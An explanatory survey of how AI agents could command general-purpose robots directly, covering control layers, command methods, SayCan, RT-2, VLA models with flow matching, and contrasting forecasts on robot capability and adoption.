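# Robots as direct physical interfaces for AI agents

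## How a robot is commanded, and where people stand in the chain

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under the control of a computer. Until recently, a person either programmed nearly every robot movement in advance or steered it live. Since 2022, researchers have also connected robots to large language models, the kind behind chatbots, which can turn an everyday request into steps. In 2026, coding agents built for software work began to write and repair robot programs, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. An AI agent is a general AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools or by writing and running code. The question is when such an agent could directly command a general-purpose robot, or a fleet of them, by sending it goals or motions without a person relaying, approving or carrying out each command.

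### General-purpose robots and fixed arms

Factories have used fixed arms longer than any other kind of robot. An engineer bolts the arm to the floor, often behind a fence, and arranges the parts and tools so that one motion works thousands of times. Stiff structures and high gear ratios gave early industrial arms the precision for this work, according to *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the design paper for a two-armed robot. But high gearing is a problem when the arm touches something unexpected, because a gear ratio of N multiplies the inertia of the motor's rotor by N². At 80:1, which many commercial research arms reach or exceed, the rotor's inertia is multiplied by 6,400. Such arms have to move far below their top speed wherever they make contact.

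A general-purpose robot can take on a new task in an ordinary room without anyone rebuilding the machine or the room. The term is loose and covers several kinds of body. Humanoids, such as the Unitree G1 that many laboratories use, have two legs and two arms. Other robots have two arms on a wheeled base. Four-legged robots can carry an arm on their backs, and Google's 2022 kitchen experiments used a mobile arm, which is a single arm on wheels. The body determines how long the software can take to respond. A bench arm can hold still while a model works out the next step, but a humanoid needs constant correction to stay on its feet.

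### From the request to the motor

Several layers of software turn a request such as "put the mug on the shelf" into current in a robot's motors. Each layer breaks a coarse instruction from the layer above into finer, more frequent ones for the layer below.

| Layer | What it settles for the mug | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The mug should end up on the shelf | Once per request |
| Plan | Find the mug, pick it up, go to the shelf, put it down | Once per task or per step |
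| Skill | Where the hand goes next and when the fingers close | 1 to 20 times a second, sometimes 200 |
| Path | The joint angles that take the hand there, and balance on legs | 50 to 1,000 times a second |
| Motor current | The push each motor gives at this instant | Thousands of times a second |

No standard defines these layers, and designers merge or split them as they like, but every design needs a way to connect a slow layer to a fast one. The simplest is to hold a command steady until the next arrives. *HALO* (2026), a study of people and humanoids working together, uses a planner that lays out a route once per trial, a trained network that issues a movement command twice a second, and a controller that runs at 50 hertz (Hz, times per second) to keep a G1 upright. The controller therefore runs 25 times on each movement command.

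Other systems predict a block of movements at once. In *WB-WAM* (2026), also on a G1, the model takes a camera image, the instruction and the robot's joint readings and predicts 32 steps. The robot carries out the first 20 at 20 Hz, which takes one second, and only then takes a new image. Below the model, a tracking network runs at 50 Hz and motor commands go out at 500 Hz. Working in blocks compensates for the large model's slowness, but if the mug slides during that second, the tracking network can keep the robot standing while the hand still goes to the old place.

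The lowest-level control loops run beside the motors. *Design, analysis and control of the series-parallel hybrid RH5 humanoid robot* (2021) describes a position loop running at 1,000 Hz, a velocity loop at 4,000 Hz and a current loop at 32,000 Hz. In this kind of cascade, the position loop compares the joint's angle with its target and outputs a speed, the velocity loop turns the error in speed into a current, and the current loop drives the motor to match. *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's account of its own humanoid, gives rates of 200 Hz for joint targets and 1,000 Hz for balance, and reports that a single network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for whole-body control. Trained models can also run their own parts at different speeds. *NebulaVLA* (2026) runs its planning part at about 10 Hz and its movement part at about 20 Hz.

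A large language model is far too slow to run the lower levels of control, but it doesn't need to. An AI agent commanding a robot takes over the goal, the plan and sometimes the skill, and leaves the rest to controllers already in the machine.

### Four ways to get the mug onto the shelf

The oldest way to command a robot is with a fixed program. A programmer stores the positions of the mug and the shelf, the path between them, and the moments when the gripper closes and opens, and the robot replays them. If the mug is ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. A programmer can add a camera and more branches, but *LEO-RobotAgent* (Chen, Luo and Meng, 2025) repeats the common criticism that developers must write dedicated logic for each task, the program grows with the task, and little of it can be reused for the next one. On walking robots, the same practice meant separate controllers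 for legs and arms, which software joined in a rigid order. Figure gives that order as walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again. The programmer and the installer do their work beforehand, so a fixed program needs almost nobody while the robot moves. It is the least attended of the four methods, but people must return whenever something changes.

In teleoperation a person moves or steers the robot from a distance, supplying the goal, the plan and the skill. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) gives the timing of a set-up that can work this way. A workstation captures body movements, converts them to the robot's proportions and sends them over Wi-Fi 50 times a second. The robot's own computer runs a network that follows these movements at the same rate while keeping the robot balanced, and the motor interface below it runs at 500 Hz. To put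 the mug away, the operator mimes reaching for it and the robot's hand closes on the real mug. The operator has to stay for the whole task. Morgan and colleagues gave their robot a human-like arrangement of shoulder, elbow and wrist partly to make it easy for an operator to steer.

The third way is to give the written instruction to a trained policy, the rule or network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. A robot foundation model is a large model trained on data from many robots and tasks so that others can adapt it. One that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The policy in *StairVLA* (2026) takes the instruction, two camera views and eight numbers describing the robot's state. It outputs seven numbers that shift the hand, turn it and set the gripper, and a standard calculation called inverse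 kinematics converts the new hand position into joint angles. The researchers capped each step at 5 cm and 0.20 radians (about 11 degrees) and each joint at 25 degrees a second. The policy ran at 8 Hz on one task and 20 Hz on another, and the arm waited whenever it ran out of predicted movements.

The neural network that controls a robot can run on a separate computer. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a remote computer sends a small arm ten joint targets at a time. The arm was meant to run at 30 Hz but reached only 18.5 to 19.9 Hz in bench tests. With a vision-language-action model (VLA), a person still writes the instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and in most experiments someone also watches the robot and resets the objects for the next attempt.

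In the fourth way, an AI agent writes that instruction or does without it. Two common pieces of software make this practical. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is open-source software that, despite its name, is mostly a messaging system linking a robot's sensors, planners and motors. The camera publishes pictures on a named channel, a planner answers requests for a route, and a long job such as driving across a room reports its progress. Any program on the network with access can read the channels and send commands. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that AI models use to find and call outside tools. A small server program lists its tools, each with a description and the inputs it expects, and the model replies with a structured request that names one. When an MCP server connects a model to a ROS robot, the robot's camera, wheels and gripper appear in the model's tool list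 alongside tools such as web search.

Moncada-Ramirez, Ruiz-Sarmiento and Gonzalez-Jimenez (2026), in *Human-Robot Interaction in GenAI Architectures via the Agent-Client Protocol*, built this arrangement on a mobile robot named Sancho. The agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and calls the next tool. To put the mug on the shelf, it would call an object detector to get the mug's coordinates, drive to the mug, grasp it, drive to the shelf and let go. One round of interaction took 36.9 seconds on average, nearly all of it model computation and physical movement. The two protocols added 171.6 milliseconds.

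An agent can also write a program and run it, which researchers call code as policy. In an example adapted from Li and colleagues, the program would find the mug's outline in the image, estimate its position, choose a grasp on the handle, lift the mug, move it above the shelf, lower it and release it. Unlike a tool call, which is a single decision that the robot carries out at once, a program sets out ahead of time when to branch and what to repeat. It also remains after it runs, so if the request changes to the upper shelf, changing one target may be enough. Some agents call a VLA as one tool among others. The most direct arrangement is model as policy, in which the general model picks each motion target itself, with no trained robot policy between it and the robot.

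In this fourth way, the person's place in the chain depends on a setting. Sancho's agent can ask the user for permission before a sensitive action, and the user can cancel a task while the robot is moving. The design also includes modes ranging from passive sensing through supervised movement to full autonomy, and the user can switch between them during a session. Chen and colleagues let the user interrupt their agent at any point. In one test, their drone found an object and then needed a second instruction from a person before flying to it.

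The same roles recur in all four ways of commanding a robot. The owner decides whether anyone else may use the machine. An installer mounts it, calibrates the cameras, connects it to a network and sets limits such as the 5 cm step. An operator steers or rescues it, and an approver approves or rejects proposed actions. Any of these people is a human intermediary if they must act after the agent decides and before the robot moves. An owner who gave standing permission last month is therefore not an intermediary today, and neither is the installer of a working robot. But if the agent hires a robot that is still in its crate, the installer is as much an intermediary as a remote pilot.

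### SayCan, Code as Policies and RT-2

The last two ways grew out of three projects at Google. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, which used a language model to help choose a robot's next step from a fixed set of skills. The team had defined 551 short skills for a mobile arm in an office kitchen, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". Given a request *i*, the language model scored how well each description ℓ would serve as the next step, p(ℓ | *i*). A second trained function estimated the chance *c* that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state *s*, p(*c* | *s*, ℓ). The robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two and repeated the process until "done" scored best. Multiplying the two gave a low score to useful steps the robot couldn't currently do, such as "pick up the mug" with no mug in view. On 101 requests,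 human raters accepted 84% of the plans and 74% of the results in a mock kitchen, and 81% and 60% in the real one. Without the second term, acceptable plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%.

SayCan showed that a robot performed better with a better language model. With FLAN, an older kind of model, the same system planned correctly 70% of the time and succeeded 61% of the time. The improvement was limited by the robot's physical skills. When the team added drawer skills, the model planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the arm completed only a third of them.

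*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the menu of trained skills with short Python programs, written by a model, that called functions for seeing and moving. A request to move a can "a bit to the right" therefore needed no trained skill of its own. In simulated table-top tests with unfamiliar instructions and objects, the programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks, against 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in words. The team also showed examples on real robots but did not count successes. The software refused to run programs that imported other code or called certain risky Python functions, which protects the computer but does not limit where the arm goes. The team acknowledged that a program could do only what its supplied functions allowed, and that nobody could tell beforehand whether it would be right.

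RT-2 combined the steps from instruction to hand movement in one network. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) represented each movement as a row of eight whole numbers, so that a model that answered questions about pictures could also output movements. They called such systems vision-language-action models. Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 followed commands absent from its robot data, such as placing an object on a particular number or icon. Training on web text and pictures widened its choice of what to pick up and where to put it, but its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on cloud computers and produced one to three movements a second.

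### What direct command requires

An agent can command a robot directly only when four conditions are met together. The first is control, which means that the agent's tool calls, programs or motion targets produce the right movements for the goal. The second is that the robot works without intervention, so that no person has to correct it, reset it or take over while it is working by itself. In SayCan's real kitchen, the robot failed to complete four requests in ten, and in a home someone would have had to finish the job.

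The agent must also be able to reach a robot that is charged, connected and open to outside software, and whose owner is willing to lend it or hire it out. Finally, the owner, the manufacturer and the law must all allow the robot to act on a command without a person approving it. Sancho's mode switch shows that this last condition takes little software, but not how many owners would use the switch.

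A robot can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A laboratory may let an agent use its robot at any hour without approval, yet still need a student in the room to pick up what the robot drops. A welding arm in a car plant may run all week without anyone touching it, but on a network that no outside agent can enter.

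## Three views on when software agents will command robots

People who forecast when AI agents will act in the physical world tend to start from the condition they know best. Researchers at AI companies focus on control, because they can measure how well each new model handles a robot. Roboticists and people who study past technologies focus on errors and the people needed to correct them. Writers on economic growth focus on the number of machines and how it would change once AI can run a factory. Their forecasts for 2027 to 2030 differ as a result. None of the writers below predicts the year when agents will command robots directly. They date things that direct command depends on, such as capable robot hands or factory output, or they set a condition and leave the year open.

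### Robot skill as a by-product of general progress

In August 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude model could not operate an off-the-shelf robot dog alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ten months later, a newer Claude model did the programming about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) concluded in *Project Fetch* that "we are plausibly entering the early era of physical agentic AI".

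Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to teach Claude robotics, and that the improvement came from scaling up the models in general. If so, each release should bring more of this skill, whether or not anyone collects robot data. An agent also has less to learn than a robot policy, because it can use an off-the-shelf robot as a tool and leave balance to the robot's built-in controllers. The researchers compare this with programming, where models first used existing text-editing commands and later built their own tools. In cybersecurity, they have seen models help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work alone. They say robotics has started to follow the same progression.

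In Anthropic's earlier Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and depended on people for all physical work. Anthropic presents the robot dog as the natural next step, with robots replacing those people. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, which covers drone tests with the firm Andon Labs, says models are on course to handle off-the-shelf robots almost as easily as coding agents handle software.

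Better connections between models and machines would help too. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed an interface meant to let scientists connect any model to their equipment, according to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026). Only a "handful" of laboratories and manufacturers had early access, and connecting a model to laboratory equipment is a narrower task than connecting it to a general-purpose robot. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, predicted in March that "every industrial company will become a robotics company", but he did not say when.

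Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who has stressed how little training data robots have, gives a more guarded reason for optimism. In remarks published in Spanish by the Mexican site Cuarto Poder, he says that conventional engineering is reliable but doesn't generalise, while vision-language-action models generalise but aren't yet safe. He thinks AI-written code could bridge the two. An agent can assemble a new program for each task from parts that engineers already trust. This supports the forecast about control, though for a different reason from Anthropic's, because Goldberg's hope depends on the agent's programs still using conventional engineering.

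Anthropic's evidence is narrower than its forecast. A researcher approved Claude's commands during the 2026 tests, so even in the successful runs Claude did not command the robot directly. Most of the timed work was programming. Claude failed at fetching the ball, which required it to see how far the ball had strayed and quickly adjust the next movement. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do this with more time and supporting software, but they acknowledge that "there may be substantial barriers" to language models adapting to physical work in general.

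They offer no dates. If the pace of that one year held, agents would be using off-the-shelf robots for limited jobs in 2027 or 2028, and by 2030 the people still involved would mostly be owners and approvers rather than operators. The forecast would look wrong if models in 2028 wrote excellent robot programs but still could not get a robot to bring back the ball.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

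The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI models will keep improving but expect the economic effects to take decades. Their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) depends on separating four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Someone invents a method, such as the large language model, and someone builds a product with it. A person or firm then decides to use the product, and that use spreads through society, which may mean changing how firms work and what the law allows. A better model speeds up the first stage directly and the others only partly.

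Narayanan and Kapoor begin with safety. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning that predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk and insurance risk. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques, because people can inspect a simple model but struggle to foresee how a complex one will fail. They cite a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own checks, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it drew on diagnoses doctors had already made.

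AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed harder driving, which produced better data, which improved the software. That loop took over two decades because safety limited how much driving each round could add. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that a system can do a task long before anyone can depend on it to do the task every time.

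Even after a product becomes reliable, organisations need time to adapt to it. Factory owners who swapped steam for electric motors saw little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came once they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention robots only in passing, but their argument extends easily to them. A household robot faces the same problem as an early self-driving car. It needs a lot of practice in real homes to become safe, but nobody will let it practise unsupervised until it is safe. The argument is weaker for robots whose mistakes do little harm, such as those that sort parts behind a fence or move test tubes in a locked laboratory at night. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own premises, agents could command those machines fairly soon, before they command household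 robots. Their analysis also leaves out military AI.

They think that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of automation, so either people approve actions without checking them or the business loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic stops and giving each system access only to what it needs. In their view, an agent could therefore command a robot directly, as long as people set its limits and could step in. They expect such arrangements to take decades to spread to places where mistakes can hurt people.

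They therefore forecast that adoption in high-stakes uses will remain slow through 2030. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

Critics have mostly disputed the essay's conclusion rather than its premises. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts its points about the reliability gap and slow adoption in safety-critical work, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use them to play down AI's impact. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, disputes how much the delay matters. He says that nobody knows whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the work people do at a competitive cost, will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of adoption are "a rounding error" beside that uncertainty. He adds that generative AI has spread faster than the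 personal computer did.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned that comparison. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did. These figures are two years old, and use has grown since. The personal computer is a better guide to robot adoption than the chatbot, because someone has to buy or rent a robot and find room for it.

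### Hands that cannot feel and legs that fall

Rodney Brooks focuses on the robots themselves. He has worked in AI since 1976, began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and founded companies whose products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks criticizes a plan he attributes to the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla, which expect to give robots skilled hands by training a network on a large amount of video of people using theirs.

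The plan's supporters draw confidence from speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where engineers replaced hand-built rules with networks trained on large amounts of data. Brooks replies that none of those networks began with raw data. For speech, engineers first cut the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands, using what telephone companies had learned about which parts of a voice a listener needs. For images, they built networks that recognise a shape wherever it appears in the picture, a design based on research into the brains of cats and monkeys. For language, they broke text into roughly 50,000 common fragments and gave each one a position in a space of thousands of dimensions, so that related fragments lay close together. In each case, people had already spent a long time learning to record sound, images or text and send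 them to others to hear, see or read.

No standard device records what a hand feels, stores it and plays it back to another person, though people depend heavily on touch. Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and research that distinguishes fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. He also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she drops matches, fumbles and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that if a skill depends on touch, more film won't produce it, because film doesn't record touch.

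Brooks also objects that the networks learn a policy that only reacts to the present instant. He suggests that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he is confident for the next ten years that companies are collecting the wrong data and training for the wrong thing, but that his doubts about whether learning is the right approach at all "may not hold up".

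Brooks argues that full-size walking robots are dangerous to stand near. Today's two-legged robots stay upright by driving their stiff legs with powerful motors whenever they start to tip. If the robot falls anyway, its legs are already moving fast and will hit whatever is in the way. When a robot grows by a factor *s* in every direction, its mass grows by *s*³, and so does the energy its limbs carry at a given speed. A robot 1.5 times as tall carries about 3.4 times the energy, and one twice as tall carries 8 times. People who have felt safe beside a child-sized humanoid have therefore learned little about the danger of an adult-sized one. Brooks advises staying 3 metres from any full-size robot that is walking, and he doubts that anyone will certify such machines to share space with people until someone invents a safer way to walk. He notes that makers can build lighter robots, but these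 can't carry much or hold up an elderly person.

From all this Brooks draws dated predictions, some from 2018 and some from 2025. When he reviewed the older ones in the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared himself already right that robots would not be giving elderly people physical help before 2028, and left the other dates below open:

| What Brooks expects | When |
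|---|---|
| Robots that give elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028, and "much, much further away" in practice |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hopes |
| An expensive robot that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2030 |
| An affordable one | Not before 2035 |
| Robot hands in real use that compare with human hands | Not before 2036 |

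He now thinks the two dates for home robots may be too early, because no laboratory has demonstrated the ability and the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. In the 2025 essay, he estimated that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. He therefore expects many videos but little useful work from humanoids between 2027 and 2030.

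Brooks also expects people to keep supporting machines that appear to run on their own. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis met thousands of dark traffic lights. Some sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo's staff can also send commands to a car, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks says that companies' plans for humanoid robots in homes all involve a remote person too.

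### What Brooks's critics answer

In the comments under Brooks's essay, one reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she couldn't do what factory workers do all day, such as reaching into a space they can't see and pulling out the right part. Another reader agreed that video alone won't suffice but argued that a robot could learn the same tasks from other signals, such as infrared or pressure sensors. Brooks said he didn't disagree. He claims only that ordinary cameras, which he says Tesla and Figure rely on, won't be enough.

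The match experiment fits this narrower claim. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, using habits she had formed while she could feel. A machine that never had touch might learn a different way to do it. The films therefore show that touch makes the task quicker and surer, but not whether a robot could do it without touch.

Language models raise a harder problem for Brooks. For decades many experts thought a machine could not master language without experiencing the things words refer to, and he concedes that language models surprised nearly everyone by mastering it without that experience. A reader asked whether robots might likewise learn to use their hands from enough video, then gave part of the answer by noting that the internet has far less data on hands at work than it has text.

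Binder gives the best answer to Brooks, though he doesn't mention him. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. If a person can do skilled work through a crude gripper, the gripper isn't what holds robots back. Today's systems already fold laundry and assemble boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder also expects factories to change the work to suit the machine, for example by mounting a tool straight onto the arm so nothing has to grip it. But the hooks and manipulators are controlled by people with a lifetime of touch experience, so they show that the hardware is sufficient but leave open the question Brooks raised about learning.

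Brooks argues only against humanoids meant to do everything people do with their hands, not against general-purpose robots as a whole. He allows that robot dexterity "may improve markedly" by 2036 and still fall far short of a human hand. An agent that needs boxes moved doesn't need a robot that can button a shirt. He says his own company's warehouse robots run without remote operators, though workers on the floor can grab one and redirect it.

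Brooks and a commenter who appears to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of a humanoid called Digit, disagree about when walking robots will be safe around people. The commenter agreed that for now the robot has to work apart from people, but called a 24-month plan for an industrial robot that could safely leave its enclosure a "conservative timeline". That points to late 2027. Brooks, who once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not.

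### Scarce machines that build more machines

Binder and the research group Forethought reach the largest numbers by assuming AI that doesn't exist yet. Binder says that current systems are "not close to AGI" and that he has failed to automate his own job. He asks what would follow if AI systems reached AGI.

His first premise is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote work includes engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and Binder sees no further barrier to using those skills to control a robot's arm. Ilie and colleagues have begun to test this claim, and the stray beach ball is slight evidence that the skills don't transfer automatically.

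The next premise is that the robots would be cheap. A humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, and Binder expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars if produced in similar volumes. Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, and assumes the robot works as fast as the person, never stops and always has something to do. Brooks thinks the hardware has much less room to get cheaper. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, which might allow a fourfold fall in price but nothing like the steady fall in the cost of computing.

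The conclusion depends on the supply of workers. Today, building another factory is of little use if nobody can staff it, so rich economies consume most of what they make. If factories could make robot workers, owners would reinvest the output in more factories and robots, and Binder estimates that production could double about once a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates a similar rate for an economy with today's physical technology in which AI does all the thinking.

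For direct command, the order of events in the Forethought account matters more than the growth rate. AI first directs human workers, which the researchers say could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, so this stage has more human intermediaries than ever. Robots then replace the workers, and machines built at the scale of molecules come last. The later growth depends on removing the human intermediaries, because an economy that needed a remote pilot for every robot would be limited by its supply of pilots, just as today's is limited by its supply of workers. The argument therefore assumes direct command of robots, and anyone who doubts that assumption can set the growth figures aside.

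Forethought has since taken a bolder view. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, its researchers Davidson and MacAskill say the case for AI-driven self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, and they discuss production that doubles every week.

Binder gives no year for any of this, but he thinks that if AGI arrived today, robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines within a few years, while total production would take several years to double. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research organisation Epoch AI also consider this early period, but without AI managers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), they suppose that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027 and that ordinary engineers and workers run the factories. They judge that makers could clearly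 reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million, up from about 16,000 in 2025. They say most humanoids today can't do much useful work and are bought largely for research and marketing. So even with a breakthrough in 2027, most of the increase in robots would come after 2030, and without one there is little reason for it to start.

Binder is the most confident of these writers that governments will permit the robots. He expects regulation to slow them but not stop them, because any state or country that refused would see a neighbour grow rich. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from the history of self-driving cars. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, a robotaxi company with a poorer safety record than Waymo's, and Cruise fell behind. Both accounts could be right in different places, in which case the first countries to allow unattended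 robots would matter more than the average country.

### The facts on which they part

The disagreement is partly about which work counts. Ilie and colleagues count a model's success at using a robot for limited purposes, while Brooks considers everything a person's hands can do. He is much more sceptical about that full range than about limited uses. Denain and Rivière expect the earliest demand to come from logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, which don't require a fully dexterous hand. Tests can show how much paid work a wheeled robot with a simple gripper can do. If it is a large share, Brooks can be right about touch and still wrong about how soon robots will matter.

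They also disagree about whether skill at programming a robot leads to skill at moving one. The Anthropic researchers expect it to, based on the record of earlier models, and Binder assumes it will once AI is good enough. Brooks thinks physical skill requires data on touch, which most humanoid training projects don't collect. The useful evidence is how well a general model corrects itself during a movement, with no trained policy to help and no person nearby.

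The number of people behind each machine also matters. Brooks reports that staff and gig workers support Waymo's taxis, while his own warehouse robots have no remote staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move from approving single actions to overseeing many. Counting human interventions per hour of work would distinguish these cases and show whether people are no longer involved or are only working from somewhere else.

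The three views differ most on growth. Brooks was surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew 38% a year for eight years, a rate he calls very high for any complex technology. Binder's automated economy would grow 100% a year. Humanoid production has recently grown faster than either, doubling about every six months, but from so small a base that Denain and Rivière call the trend anomalous. Production figures for 2027 and 2028 will be more informative than current ones if buyers are by then paying for the robots' work.

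## How robots learn general skills, and how far the skills carry over

An AI agent that gives a robot written instructions is limited by what the robot's policy has learned. If the policy can lift only mugs like those in its training data, the agent needs another method or a person's help to lift a different one. Physical Intelligence and Nvidia have published enough detail about their respective robot foundation models, π0.5 and GR00T N1, to trace how the models turn camera images and instructions into motor commands.

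### From a camera image to one second of movement

Like RT-2, most VLAs start as a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about pictures, and then train on robot recordings. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model for a robot with two arms on a wheeled base.

When someone asks this robot to put away the dishes, an image encoder cuts each picture from its cameras into patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers. A text encoder converts the words of the request into lists of numbers too, and the robot's joint angles go in as text. The main network compares all these lists, which lets it connect the word "dishes" with the patches that show plates.

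The model then writes a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and works out the movements for that. Black and colleagues write the two steps as

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

where ℓ is the request, o is what the robot senses, ℓ̂ is the smaller instruction and a is the movement. Once the model has settled on "pick up the plate", the original request has no further effect on that movement.

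A second, smaller network called the action expert produces the movement. It outputs 50 sets of targets, enough for one second of movement at 50 Hz. Each set has 18 or 19 numbers covering the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Simple controllers move each joint towards its target. No other software plans a path or checks for collisions, so only the learned movements keep the robot from hitting the tap.

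Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar design for humanoids. The vision-language part holds 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters and runs at 10 Hz, while a separate action part runs at 120 Hz. A small network for each kind of body translates its readings and movements to and from a common format, because robots differ in how many joints they have. The model took 63.9 milliseconds to produce a block of 16 movements on one data-centre graphics processor.

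An agent could take over the step in which π0.5 writes its own smaller instruction. Black and colleagues tested several ways of doing that step in mock kitchens and bedrooms. π0.5 performed better with its own instructions than with a human expert's, and worst with those GPT-4 picked from a list of common subtasks. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about today's agents. The human expert's result is more relevant to them, because the model had learned which instructions its own movements could carry out, and an agent directing an unfamiliar robot policy would have to discover that.

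### Flow matching

Both models produce movements by a method called flow matching, which can handle demonstrations where people do the same task in different ways. If an operator reached round the left of a bottle half the time and round the right the other half, a network trained to give one best answer would tend to average the two paths and hit the bottle. Flow matching starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps towards a plausible movement, so different starting numbers can lead to the left or to the right.

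Training takes a real movement a from a demonstration, random noise ε of the same size, and a number τ between 0 and 1. It mixes the first two:

x(τ) = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real movement. In between, it travels in a straight line at the constant velocity a − ε. The network V receives the mixture, the value of τ, the camera images and the instruction, and it has to predict that velocity. Training reduces the squared error

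‖V(x(τ), τ, o, ℓ) − (a − ε)‖²

over a great many demonstrations and random draws. To make a new movement, the software starts from noise and takes K steps:

x(τ + 1/K) = x(τ) + V/K

For example, suppose a is a single number, 0.6, representing a sideways movement of the hand on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise is −1.0. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−1.0) = −0.6, and the correct velocity is 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6. If the network predicts 1.4, the squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts the network to reduce this error.

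When the robot is working, the correct action isn't known in advance. The software starts from a random number, here −1.0, and the network outputs a velocity at each step. If the velocity is always 1.6, four steps of 0.4 take the number through −0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 to 0.6. If it is always 1.4, the number ends at 0.4 and the hand stops short. The real models do this for every number in the block at once. GR00T N1 takes four steps and π0.5 takes ten.

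The published formulas differ in sign. Black and colleagues define the velocity as ε − a rather than a − ε, which works as long as each step subtracts the prediction. The GR00T N1 team also defines it as ε − a but then adds the prediction, which would move the action away from the demonstration, so one of their two signs must be a mistake.

Flow matching is fast to run but slow to train, so Physical Intelligence first trained π0.5 to write movements as a compressed code, one symbol at a time, the way a language model writes words. The company added the flow-matching action expert for the last 80,000 of 360,000 training steps because the first method would be too slow on a moving robot.

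### Models that also predict the video

Vision-language models are trained on still pictures, so they learn what a shoelace looks like but not how one comes undone. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason a VLA can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data included that skill, a limit RT-2 also had.

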